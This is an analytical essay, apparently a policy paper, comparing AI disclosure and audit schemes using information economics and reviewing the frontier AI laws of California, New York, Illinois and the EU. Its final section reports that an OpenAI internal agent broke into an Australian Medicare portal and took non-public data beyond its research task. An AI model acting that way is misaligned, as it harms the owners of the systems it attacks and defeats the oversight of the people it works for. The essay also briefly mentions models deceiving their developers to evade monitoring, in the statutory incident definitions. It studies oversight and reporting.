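Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements if each becomes more valuable in every decision problem when the other is available. If each becomes less valuable in every problem, they are substitutes. The value of a scheme here is the reduction in loss per model, with independent errors:

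| | L = 5 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 0.090 | 0.340 |
| Screen added to the audit | 0.002 | 0.413 |
| Audit alone | 0.205 | 0 |
| Audit added to the screen | 0.117 | 0.073 |

The two schemes act as substitutes when L is 5 and as complements when L is 20, so by this definition they are neither. A regulator with an L of 20 that tested the audit alone would conclude that it was worthless and miss what it could add to the screen.

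Börgers and colleagues reduce the question to a Blackwell comparison between two auxiliary signals, which we can picture as depending on a coin toss. The first gives the regulator both results on heads and neither on tails. The second gives it the screen's result on heads and the audit's on tails. The schemes are complements if the first signal dominates the second, and substitutes if the second dominates the first. Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of signals unranked, so many pairs of schemes will be neither.

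Some pairs of schemes are informative only when combined. Suppose one of a developer's two models caused an accident, and each is equally likely to be responsible. The public incident report refers to the responsible model only as "Alpha", a code name that the developer assigned at random. A confidential filing lists which model has which code name but doesn't mention the accident. Neither document alone helps identify the responsible model, but a regulator with both knows for certain which it was. Cheng and Börgers give an abstract pair with the same structure and compare it to secret sharing in cryptography.

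### Rankings that hold whatever else is known

The code-name example also shows that Blackwell dominance may not hold once a regulator has another source. A quick test that identifies the responsible model 60% of the time dominates the incident report, which is worthless by itself. But a regulator that already has the filing should prefer the report.

*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows when one signal is more valuable than another for every decision, whatever other information the decision-maker has. Each result of the more valuable signal must either reveal the state or "refine" the other signal's result, meaning that anyone who sees the first result knows exactly what the second would have been. The quick test fails this condition because its results do neither.

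This condition is stricter than garbling. The full audit dominates a summary that drops one flag in five at random, but it doesn't refine the summary, because someone with only the full audit can't tell which flags were dropped. Attaching the summary to the full audit makes it a refinement. An audit that repeats a cheaper audit's tests may also get different results, so it should include the cheaper audit's original results if the government wants a ranking that holds regardless of other evidence.

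Whitmeyer and Williams show that when information arrives in stages, the condition must hold at every date. A full investigation report that includes the text of an early incident notice meets the condition only from the day the report arrives.

### Keeping two schemes but running one

A government may be able to maintain two schemes but have only enough staff to run one on each model. If it picks the scheme after learning which decision it has to make, it is in the same position as someone with the two specialists in Wang's earlier example. It never combines the schemes' results, so the schemes don't need a common design, and it doesn't matter how much their errors overlap.

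Suppose a general-purpose scheme flags 70% of dangerous models and 22.5% of safe ones. Neither the screen nor the audit dominates it, but a regulator that can choose between those two once it knows L never needs the general scheme. When L is 5, the expected loss is 0.295 with the audit and 0.353 with the general scheme. When L is 20, it is 0.56 with the screen and 0.803 with the general scheme.

Wang proves that a choice between two sources is at least as good as a third in every decision exactly when some lottery between the two that reveals which source it drew dominates the third. A fair coin between the screen and the audit is enough here. Someone who tosses it and then forgets which one they ran will flag 70% of dangerous models and 22.5% of safe ones, the same rates as the general scheme. The theorem fails for the monotone decisions of Lehmann's order, where the better of two sources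 may beat a third in each decision although no single lottery between them does so in all decisions.

If a government pools results in a common register without recording their source, the regulator's losses can rise. Suppose half the entries come from the screen and half from the audit. When L is 20, the regulator loses 0.73 per model on average if it can see the source of each entry, and 0.803 if it can't. When L is 5, seeing the source makes no difference, because the regulator would follow the verdict of either scheme.

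*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) shows that enough extra unlabelled reports can make up for missing labels if there are two states and no source is misleading. The weaker the average source, the more reports this may take. A regulator with only a few reports on each frontier model would do better to require the labels.

### Choosing the rules one at a time

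Governments often write rules on audits and rules on incident reports separately. Accounting boards also tend to settle one topic at a time, setting what Bromwich (1980), in *The Possibility of Partial Accounting Standards*, called partial standards. Bromwich found that, even for a single user, such standards lead to the best overall system of information only under fairly restrictive conditions on the user's preferences.

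The central idea is separability. *Separability*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, uses the example of a shopping basket. If cereal is separable from the other goods, a shopper can rank the cereals without knowing what else is in the basket. In a disclosure regime, separability would mean that the best audit rule is the same whatever the incident-reporting rule.

That is unlikely if incident reports let a regulator withdraw a dangerous model sooner. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model loses 12 without a reporting duty and 6 with one, because the regulator can act before most of the harm occurs. These are the losses per model before the cost of the duty:

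| | No incident reports | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Broad screen | 0.480 | 0.420 |
| Deep audit | 0.645 | 0.345 |

The screen is better than the audit unless the regulator also has incident reports. The audit is then better, because the regulator can tolerate missing more of the dangerous models before release.

A government that chose one rule at a time could miss a better combination. Suppose the reporting duty costs 0.1 per model, and the screen and the audit cost the same. A government that already uses the screen would reject the duty, which saves only 0.06. It would also reject switching to the audit, which would raise its loss to 0.645. But if it added the duty and switched to the audit together, its total loss would fall from 0.48 to 0.445, including the cost of the duty.

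The effect of one rule can also depend on what another requires. Letting developers use code names in public incident reports does little harm if a separate rule requires them to file the key with the regulator. If officials later drop the filing rule to save money, the regulator can no longer tell which models the incident reports describe.

Other rules are easier to separate, such as those on the model test and the security inspection in the example used for Demski's theorem. If the regulator decides on release and on security orders separately, and the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up, it can choose each rule without considering the other. If the rules share a budget, the regulator must still compare how much each one reduces losses with how much it costs. It can't choose the rules separately if thieves might steal a dangerous model that it has held back, because the loss from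 weak security then depends on whether the model is dangerous.

Bromwich also considered whether separable preferences could ease the problem of information systems that can't be ranked. Such preferences could help a government compare two audit rules by looking only at the decisions that audits inform, though it may be unable to rank the rules even for those decisions. When rules affect one another significantly, Bromwich advised considering them together. In the example above, that means comparing all four combinations of pre-release check and reporting duty before adopting either rule.

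## Choosing when several schemes remain undominated

If a ranking leaves some pairs of schemes unranked, an undominated scheme may not be the best one. A scheme is undominated if no other scheme on the list beats it, but the best scheme must be at least as good as every other. The broad screen and the deep audit are both undominated, and neither is best.

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, compares rules that permit choosing only a best option with rules that permit choosing any option that nothing beats. When two options are incomparable, the first kind of rule permits neither and the second permits either. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. If a model is due for release next month, a regulator can't wait for a complete ranking.

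The partial order can still rule out some schemes. Suppose a government can buy any of four schemes at the same price: the broad screen, the deep audit, the redacted audit described earlier (40% detection, 4% false alarms) and a careless screen (80% detection, 45% false alarms). It can discard the redacted audit, which the deep audit dominates, and the careless screen, which the broad screen dominates. It can do this without knowing L, the loss from releasing a dangerous model relative to a loss of 1 from holding back a safe one. It needs a different kind of rule to choose between the broad screen and the deep audit.

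Bradley would also discard any option that ties with a discarded one. This makes no difference in Blackwell's order, where any scheme that ties with a dominated scheme is also dominated. The rule could matter to a regulator that treats small differences as ties.

### Three rules that depend on the unit

The earlier threshold analysis showed that the audit is better when L is below 7.875 and the screen when it is above. Suppose the regulator has to choose a scheme before it can settle which side L is on, although it will know L by the time it acts on a result. Three common rules would each give it an answer:

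- Expected value: give each possible L a weight and choose the scheme with the lower average loss.
- Worst case: choose the scheme whose highest expected loss is lower.
- Minimax regret: for each L, work out how much more a scheme loses than the better of the two. This is its regret. Choose the scheme whose largest regret is smaller.

The regulator can measure losses in units of wrongful holds, as the running example does, or in units of missed dangers, which means dividing every loss by L. In this table, the expected value weights L = 5 at 60% and L = 20 at 40%, the worst case covers every L from 5 to 20, and regret covers every possible L.

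| | Screen, in wrongful holds | Audit, in wrongful holds | Screen, in missed dangers | Audit, in missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.470 | 0.537 | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Worst expected loss | 0.560 | 0.900 | 0.082 | 0.059 |
| Largest regret | 0.155 | 0.369 | 0.039 | 0.022 |

All three rules favour the screen if the regulator measures losses in wrongful holds, and the audit if it measures them in missed dangers. In either unit, the screen's regret is largest when L is 4 and the audit's when L is 17.1. Converting from wrongful holds to missed dangers means dividing by L, which divides the screen's largest regret by 4 and the audit's by 17.1, enough to reverse their order.

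If L were known, changing the unit would divide both schemes' losses by the same number and would not affect the choice. When L is uncertain, the unit implicitly weights the possible values of L. Measuring losses in wrongful holds gives more weight to high values.

The regulator should measure losses in units of whichever error it can value better. If it has a good idea of the loss from a delayed release but very little idea of how much harm a dangerous model would do, it should use wrongful holds as the unit, because a wrongful hold has much the same value in every case. If it can estimate the harm but not the loss from delay, it should use missed dangers. If it is unsure of both, it has to specify how the two uncertainties are related, because none of the three rules determines that relationship.

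Comparing losses as ratios avoids the problem of units. The screen's loss is at most 1.63 times the audit's, and the audit's is at most 1.69 times the screen's, so this rule narrowly favours the screen. But it treats a rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.02 as just as serious as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, which few regulators would accept.

A rough range for L can be more useful than a more sophisticated decision rule. If L is between 6 and 20, the screen has the smaller largest regret, whether regret is counted in wrongful holds or missed dangers. If L is between 2 and 10, the audit does. The regulator could also run the screen on a random share of models and the audit on the rest. The largest regret, counted in wrongful holds, falls to 0.109 if 70% of models get the screen. Counted in missed dangers, it is smallest when 36% do.

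Another weakness of worst-case reasoning is that an unlikely case can decide the result. Suppose the regulator knows that L is 5 but won't assume anything about how common dangerous models are. The screen's expected loss peaks at 0.45, when 55% of models are dangerous, and the audit's peaks at 0.72, when 28% are. The worst-case rule therefore picks the screen, even though the audit's expected loss would be 0.115 lower per model at the 10% share that the regulator thought most likely.

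### Agreement and voting

Instead of choosing weights, a government could adopt a scheme only if everyone affected prefers it. Blackwell's order applies the same rule to every conceivable decision maker, so asking only the people affected can settle more cases. For example, developers who think L is 3 and a regulator who thinks it is 6 can still agree on the audit, but including a safety group that thinks L is 30 would prevent agreement.

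According to *Graph Aggregation* (2016), Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to rankings that may have gaps. One rule that escapes it keeps only the comparisons that everyone shares, but this rule is oligarchic, meaning that each member of a group can block a comparison. The paper also reports a result by Pini and colleagues that dictatorship returns if the rankings may have gaps but must have a best or a worst option. A committee can therefore be fair to all its members more easily if it doesn't have to name a winner, but a government choosing a scheme does have to name one.

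Voting requires less agreement. *On the Possibility of Socially-Accepted Accounting Standards* (Magee, Bertomeu and Schneider, 2016) studies votes by parties who already know the value of their own assets. A standard counts as stable if enough voters prefer it to any other. If voters may propose any standard, none is stable, whatever supermajority the rules require.

An invented example shows why. Ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10. Under full disclosure, buyers see every score. Someone then proposes a standard that puts the developers into groups, and buyers see only each group's average:

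| Scores in the group | Average | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 10 | 8.3 | 7 and 8 | 10 |
| 5, 6, 9 | 6.7 | 5 and 6 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody | Nobody |

Full disclosure loses the vote because six developers gain from being grouped and three lose. In each group, a few strong developers are hidden among a larger number of weaker ones.

Magee and colleagues then allow only standards that classify news monotonically, from worst to best. In the example, this means each group must be an unbroken run of scores. Every such group has as many developers below its average as above, so no proposal could win a majority against full disclosure. When scores are less evenly spread, more than half of the developers may be below average. The share is 63% in an exponential distribution, which has many low scores and a few very high ones. Magee and colleagues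 find that for many common distributions, requiring a supermajority of about 63% makes full disclosure the only stable standard.

The published version (Bertomeu, Magee and Schneider, 2018) puts the figure at about two thirds, close to what many standard-setting boards require. The figure needs to be higher when news may contain extreme risks, as reports on frontier AI might. The result gives a reason to fix the order of an audit's grades in law before anyone votes on how much to disclose. It doesn't show that full disclosure is best for the public, since the voters are the firms being described and each wants to look as good as possible.

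### Two permitted steps that end lower down

A government that may choose any undominated scheme can still go wrong by switching more than once. Suppose it starts with the deep audit, then switches to the broad screen after the audit misses a dangerous model. When developers complain about false alarms, it replaces the screen with the redacted audit. Both switches are allowed because the screen is incomparable with both versions of the audit. But the deep audit dominates its redacted version, so the government ends up with a worse scheme than it started with.

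| Expected loss per model | L = 5 | L = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep audit | 0.295 | 0.795 |
| Broad screen | 0.410 | 0.510 |
| Redacted audit | 0.336 | 0.900 |

No fixed value of L makes both steps improvements. If L is 5, the first step was a mistake that the second partly corrected, and if L is 15, the first step was an improvement that the second undid. The government made this error because it reacted to missed dangers one year and to false alarms the next, without considering what trade-off it was making.

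Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump, because a trader could charge the victim for each exchange. Some use it to argue that a rational agent's preferences must be complete. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, discusses Ruth Chang's version and points out that the agent's preferences never force it to take both steps. An agent can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

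Thornley also argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later choices. Suppose the policy rules out one option at the second step because it is worse than something the agent turned down earlier. If the only other option were worse still, then by transitivity it would also be worse than what the agent turned down. The agent would have foreseen this and would not have taken the first step.

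Governments can't foresee every proposal. Suppose the full audit's only qualified provider closes after the government has switched to the screen, and a court then bans the screen. That leaves the redacted audit or nothing, and the policy forbids both because they are worse than the full audit. A more practical version would apply only to schemes that the government could still bring back. Officials would compare each new proposal with those schemes and reject it if any of them dominates it.

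Two policies stricter than Thornley's, which rules out only the second step, would also prevent the trap. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* defends keeping the status quo when options are incommensurate. Bossert and Suzumura's *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (2007) analyses choices that must be at least as good as some reference option. If the audit is the reference, both policies forbid the move to the screen, even for a government that has good reason to think L is 15. Whichever scheme came first would then stay in place until someone invented one that dominated it.

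### Whether past choices should count

Some philosophers object that what an agent turned down in the past is irrelevant to what it should choose now. *Pick the sugar*, by Seamus Bradley, discusses this objection using a puzzle from Brian Hedden. Someone can't compare a safari with a scuba-diving holiday, and adding $50 of spending money to either wouldn't make them prefer it. Each holiday is in a box. On Monday they put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday they pick a box. Taking the other box would waste the money, but on Tuesday they have no preference between the two.

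A regulator could face the same puzzle. Suppose it can spend a grant on either raising the audit's detection rate from 50% to 55% or cutting the screen's false alarm rate from 40% to 38%. Neither improvement would make the schemes comparable. If the regulator improves the audit but then runs the screen, it will wish it had spent the grant on the screen.

According to Bradley, three attractive claims can't all be true: preferences can be incomplete, any option that nothing beats is permissible, and wasting the money is impermissible. Bradley rejects the second. One way to do so is to let Monday's plan limit Tuesday's choice. Adam Elga objects that a person facing the same two boxes should not have to choose differently depending on how they came to face them. Martin Peterson adds that people can't plan for choices they didn't expect.

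These objections have less force against a government. A rejected scheme is often still available, so comparing a new proposal with it means comparing present options. Statutes also exist partly to make officials follow plans made earlier. Peterson's objection is more serious in practice, and is a good reason to keep a written list of rejected schemes instead of relying on a plan.

Another dispute is about whether planning fills in an agent's missing preferences. *Why Not Subagents* argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley replied that this argument covers only agents that judge each trade by itself. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule that avoids foreseeable losses by choosing among whole plans. A critic commenting on that post thought that once an agent following the rule had picked a plan,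 it would behave as if its preferences were complete. The author answered that the agent could pick a different plan if offered the same choice again, so one choice doesn't reveal a preference.

The difference matters in that exchange because some designs for AI systems that accept being shut down rely on gaps in the systems' preferences. It matters less for a government. A government that commits to the audit for five years will act for that time as if it ranked the audit higher, but it can still admit that it has no proof that the audit is better.

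### Inaction and lobbying

Both the screen and the audit dominate having no scheme, so being unable to rank them against each other doesn't justify waiting. Even choosing between them by tossing a coin would cut the expected loss per model from 0.50 to 0.35 when L is 5, and from 0.90 to 0.73 when L is 20. A government could still have other reasons to wait, such as the cost of the schemes or the way developers would respond, but it would have to give those reasons.

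Delay can be sensible for individuals. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let some people pay a small cost to put off choosing between real goods and made others choose at once. The group that could defer generally made more consistent choices. But a regulator who defers, unlike a shopper, does not bear the consequences alone, because developers go on releasing models in the meantime.

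The worry about lobbying is harder to answer. If the theory permits either scheme, a developer who wants fewer false alarms can truthfully describe the audit as unbeaten, a rival group can say the same of the screen, and whoever has more influence decides. In *The Positive Theory of Disclosure Regulation*, Bertomeu and Cheynel model three kinds of institution that might set accounting rules: politicians seeking office, firms regulating themselves, and a body with a fixed mission. Depending on the institution, the result can be no disclosure, full disclosure or disclosure of bad news only, and political interference can leave the rules unrelated to the costs and benefits of information. They recommend a strong, politically independent body.

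A rule-setter can be independent of politicians without being independent of industry. In the published version, *Toward a positive theory of disclosure regulation*, rules tend to be more comprehensive under a self-regulated professional organisation than under direct oversight by elected politicians. Both results come from models of firms that want to raise their market prices, so they can serve as a warning about AI rules but not as a forecast.

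Governments can make lobbying harder by publishing the weights behind a choice: the range for L, the unit and the rule. Anyone who wants the audit must then argue openly that L is below 7.875, and others can ask whether that fits the government's past decisions on releases. Officials could still pick the weights to suit a scheme they had already chosen, but this would be harder if they fixed the weights before seeing the schemes' error rates.

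Pilots can help officials set the weights. By running both schemes on the same models, officials can learn how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose they set L at 5 because they expected each wrongful hold to last eight weeks, but in the pilot these holds last two. If the harm is proportional to the delay, L rises to 20 and the screen becomes the better scheme. L also depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do, which a pilot can't show.

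A review date lets a government commit to a scheme without keeping it forever. Gossner and Kuzmics, in *Preferences under Ignorance*, study someone who makes many choices before learning what any of the options is worth. If an outside option becomes available once the values are known, that person does best by choosing as if they had strict preferences throughout. This supports keeping one scheme between reviews instead of switching back and forth between two. It doesn't cover cases in which a government can learn about a scheme only by trying it, when piloting both is more useful than committing to one.

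Reviews also give lobbyists a date to prepare for. In Bertomeu and Magee's model in *Political pressures and the evolution of disclosure regulation*, political pressure slows standard-setting and can produce cycles in disclosure rules if the standard-setter favours high disclosure. A review should therefore compare any new proposal with both the current scheme and those the government has abandoned. Otherwise, a series of reviews could each approve a defensible change and still leave the government with the redacted audit.

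## Comparing the rules and proposals of 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers already face disclosure rules in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add theirs in January 2027. Nobody has measured error rates for any of these regimes, so a regulator can't compare them with a linear program or a pair of detection curves. The regulator can still check for containment, because a regime that supplies everything another does and more is at least as informative.

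### What the four regimes require

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share a core template. All cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold based on training compute misses capability gains from computing power used when a model runs.

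The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. Every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessed catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check the developer's documents. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority.

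The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires almost the same documents but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The confidential filings go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must also tell that office who owns them. The act does not protect employees who report dangers, although other laws may.

Illinois combines New York's 72-hour deadline with employee protections like California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a large developer to hire an independent third party for an annual audit.

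In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to meet them. A developer that signs the Code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before putting a model on the market. This report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced systemic risks (ALLAI, 2025). After a serious incident, the developer must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

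| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the AI Office, before sale |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Later incident reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | AI Office can request information and access |
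| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the later date for audits gives developers time to prepare. The European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which adds that developers may show that they comply without following the Code.

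The regimes also differ in what officials can do with the information. The European Commission's enforcement powers include recalling a model. None of the three state laws lets officials hold back a model because it is dangerous. State officials can fine a developer for missing or misleading documents, up to $1 million for a first violation, and use what they learn to respond to emergencies or write better laws. They therefore don't have to make the release decision in the running example, and a report that would change the Commission's decision might have no immediate use for California officials.

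### What the Illinois audit examines

The Illinois audit is a compliance audit. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially followed the law's rules on frameworks and reports, explains any serious deviation, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test whether a model is dangerous.

A compliance audit is very different from the deep audit in the running example. As in the example for Demski's theorem, we can list four states: the model is safe or dangerous, and the developer follows its framework or doesn't. A developer can carefully follow a weak framework and release a dangerous model, or ignore half of a strict framework and release a safe one. A perfect compliance audit would identify which developers follow their frameworks, but it would help with a release decision only to the extent that those developers make safer models.

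The law requires much of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing from evaluation reports. The auditor must name the people involved, explain the methods, describe the information reviewed and disclose conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The law doesn't require the auditor to report how much time or computing power the work took, or which later changes to the developer's systems would make the findings out of date.

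The auditor will see much more than anyone who reads the report. Developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything they publish, but may require them to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy and sends the same redacted copy to the state, so by default the state learns no more from the audit than the public does. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, for reasons such as trade secrets or security. Another clause keeps any unredacted report the state holds out of public records, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some.

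The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. This helps because readers can't assume that omissions are random, as the earlier example of dropped flags showed.

### Comparing the regimes in pairs

The closest thing to a clear case of dominance is Illinois over New York. From 2028, Illinois will require the same kinds of public report and confidential filing as New York, with the same incident deadline, plus an audit and a protected channel for employees. One difference favours New York, which requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk, while Illinois requires only a description of the developer's approach. This probably won't matter, since a company that has written a detailed framework for New York has little reason to publish a vaguer one for Illinois.

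The ranking assumes that the audit won't change what developers write in their frameworks. All three states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so once an auditor checks compliance every year, the developer may prefer to promise less. If frameworks became vaguer for this reason, the public would gain an audit but lose some of the detail that makes an audit useful.

Illinois also ranks above California from 2028, on the further condition that developers either update their early notices or would have written the same short statement on day 15 anyway. Otherwise, a notice sent after 72 hours in Illinois may contain less than one sent after 15 days in California, because the company has had less time to investigate. All three states let developers amend a notice but don't require it, and the legal minimum is low: the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a short description.

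New York's and California's regimes can't be ranked, because New York gets earlier notices and learns who owns the companies, while California may hear from employees. A government that didn't expect employees to come forward could treat New York's regime as better, subject to the same condition about updates.

Europe's regime can't be ranked against any of the state laws, because which one gives more information depends on who receives it. The Model Report reaches the AI Office before the model goes on sale, while the state reports may appear on the day of release. If a developer wrote its public summary using only what was in its Model Report, the Model Report would be at least as informative as the summary to anyone who had both. But a researcher in Chicago can read only the summary.

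Incident reports differ in speed and depth. New York and Illinois will usually receive reports sooner, since their three-day deadline is shorter than most of the European ones. The AI Office will later receive an account of the incident's root cause and the company's response, which no state requires. Neither arrangement dominates the other under Renou and Venel's condition for delayed sources. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That may make European developers more willing to report, though the law firm is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice.

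| Pair | Which contains the other? | What prevents or limits the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (from 2028) and New York | Illinois | Frameworks must be equally detailed |
| Illinois (from 2028) and California | Illinois | Developers must update early notices |
| New York and California | Neither | Faster notices against employee reports |
| EU and any of the three states | Neither | Fuller filings against public reports; different incident definitions |

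During 2027, the Illinois regime won't provide all the information that comes from either of the other two states' regimes, because its framework and audit duties won't have started. From 2028, Illinois and the EU will have the only undominated regimes of the four. A government that wanted to copy one of the four could then rule out the other two states' regimes, unless it objected to the cost or side effects of the Illinois audit.

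Such a government can also read everything that developers publish under the other laws. Anyone in Canberra or Ottawa can read a framework that a company posts for California and, from 2028, the redacted audits from Illinois. Copying the publication rules would therefore add little for companies that already comply with them. The government lacks the information in confidential filings and incident reports, especially about incidents on its own territory.

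### Narrow and broad definitions of an incident

A reporting deadline has no effect on events that the law doesn't count as incidents. The three states use almost the same four categories of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
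- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category covers a near miss. The European rules also cover a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model caused a power cut that injured nobody and cost $200 million, a European developer might have to report it within days, while none of the three states would require a report. But California could require a report when a model deceives its developer without causing harm, which a definition based on harm would not cover.

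California's law contains a second definition in its chapter on employee protections, which also counts theft of a model's weights that damages only property. This definition affects which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

In the earlier example with invented figures, a regulator had a 21% chance of learning about a dangerous model from incident reports within a year. If only one incident in five meets the legal definition, that chance falls to 4.2%. If 10% of models are dangerous and safe ones never cause incidents, a year without a report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to 8.1% under the broad definition. Under the narrow one, it lowers the chance only to 9.6%, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence of safety.

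A broad register dominates a narrow one if companies report the serious cases just as reliably and mark them as serious, because the regulator can then ignore everything else. Without those marks, the regulator may take longer to find the serious cases, and Blackwell's order doesn't account for that extra time.

Incident reports also can't replace a periodic audit. A company with weak controls and good luck would have nothing to report, but an auditor might notice that the controls were weak. But with audits alone, if one ended in March, a serious incident in April would go unreported until the following year.

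### Federal rules and state reports

Federal bills and executive actions also propose outside assessment of AI in the United States. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys them along with state laws and suggestions from industry. A federal rule could add to what the states learn, but could also replace some of it.

All three state laws allow a developer to report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's own. The federal rule must be about as strict or stricter, but it doesn't have to require reports to the state. New York's law requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it. The California and Illinois laws don't, so officials there could learn less than they would without the federal rule, unless federal agencies passed the reports on.

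Illinois accepts a federal rule in place of its own only if that rule also requires comparable outside audits. A federal reporting duty without audits would therefore leave the Illinois regime in place, including both its incident notices and its audits.

### A breach in Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

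OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

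Suppose that all four regimes had been fully in force and that every deadline ran from 12 August:

| Duty | Latest date for a signal | Did this breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| New York or Illinois incident notice | 15 August | Apparently not |
| California incident notice | 27 August | Apparently not |
| First report under the EU Code | 27 August | Doubtful |
| Quarterly summary of internal risks | Mid-November | Only if the company's risk assessment covered it |
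| Illinois audit | The next yearly report | Only as a sign of weak controls |

The breach doesn't seem to fit any of the states' four categories. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. The agent got past the defences of a government website, but the published accounts don't describe it deceiving OpenAI. The state laws list autonomous cyberattacks under catastrophic risk, but they require a report only if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale. New York's shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference.

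It is less clear whether the European rules cover the breach. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or deleted data, so the breach may not have been serious enough to qualify. The rules also may not apply because the agent was internal and the computer system was outside Europe.

The quarterly summary of internal risks fits the case better, since the risk came from a company's own use of a model. But the developer has to summarise its risk assessments and doesn't have to list incidents. Even if the next summary had mentioned the breach, the chance of it arriving before 10 September would have been about 32%, assuming it was equally likely to be due on any day in the three months after 12 August.

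A model report would not have helped, because developers write those for models they release. An employee could have told the California Attorney General, but the law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and this breach may have been neither.

A notice would also have gone to the wrong government. California and Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and to bodies in their own state, but neither state's law mentions foreign governments. New York's office has discretion to send them to "other governmental entities." None of the three laws requires a developer to warn the owner of a system its model attacked.

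A broader rule could cover any break-in by a model and require notice to the victim. Under such a rule, Services Australia would have known about the breach 26 days earlier with a 72-hour deadline, or 14 days earlier with a 15-day deadline. The longest delay was the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, before any deadline could start. Halving that delay would have saved 27 days, more than the 72-hour deadline would have. Governments could therefore gain more from requiring developers to monitor their agents than from cutting a deadline from 15 days to three.

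OpenAI said the remaining delay was because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). An early, rough report would clearly have been better for the portal's owner, because checking a website for a security hole takes little effort even if the warning turns out to be wrong. Deciding whether OpenAI broke the law, however, requires the full account. A rule that required both reports, like the European sequence of first report, updates and final report, would have given both the portal's owner and those judging OpenAI's conduct what they needed.

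Waiting didn't bring certainty either. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that two weeks after the email, the prime minister could say only that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

Australia's government may introduce its own AI safety law in 2027. If that law copied its definition of an incident from any of the three US states, it would still not require anyone to report a repeat of this breach.

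### What analysts want changed

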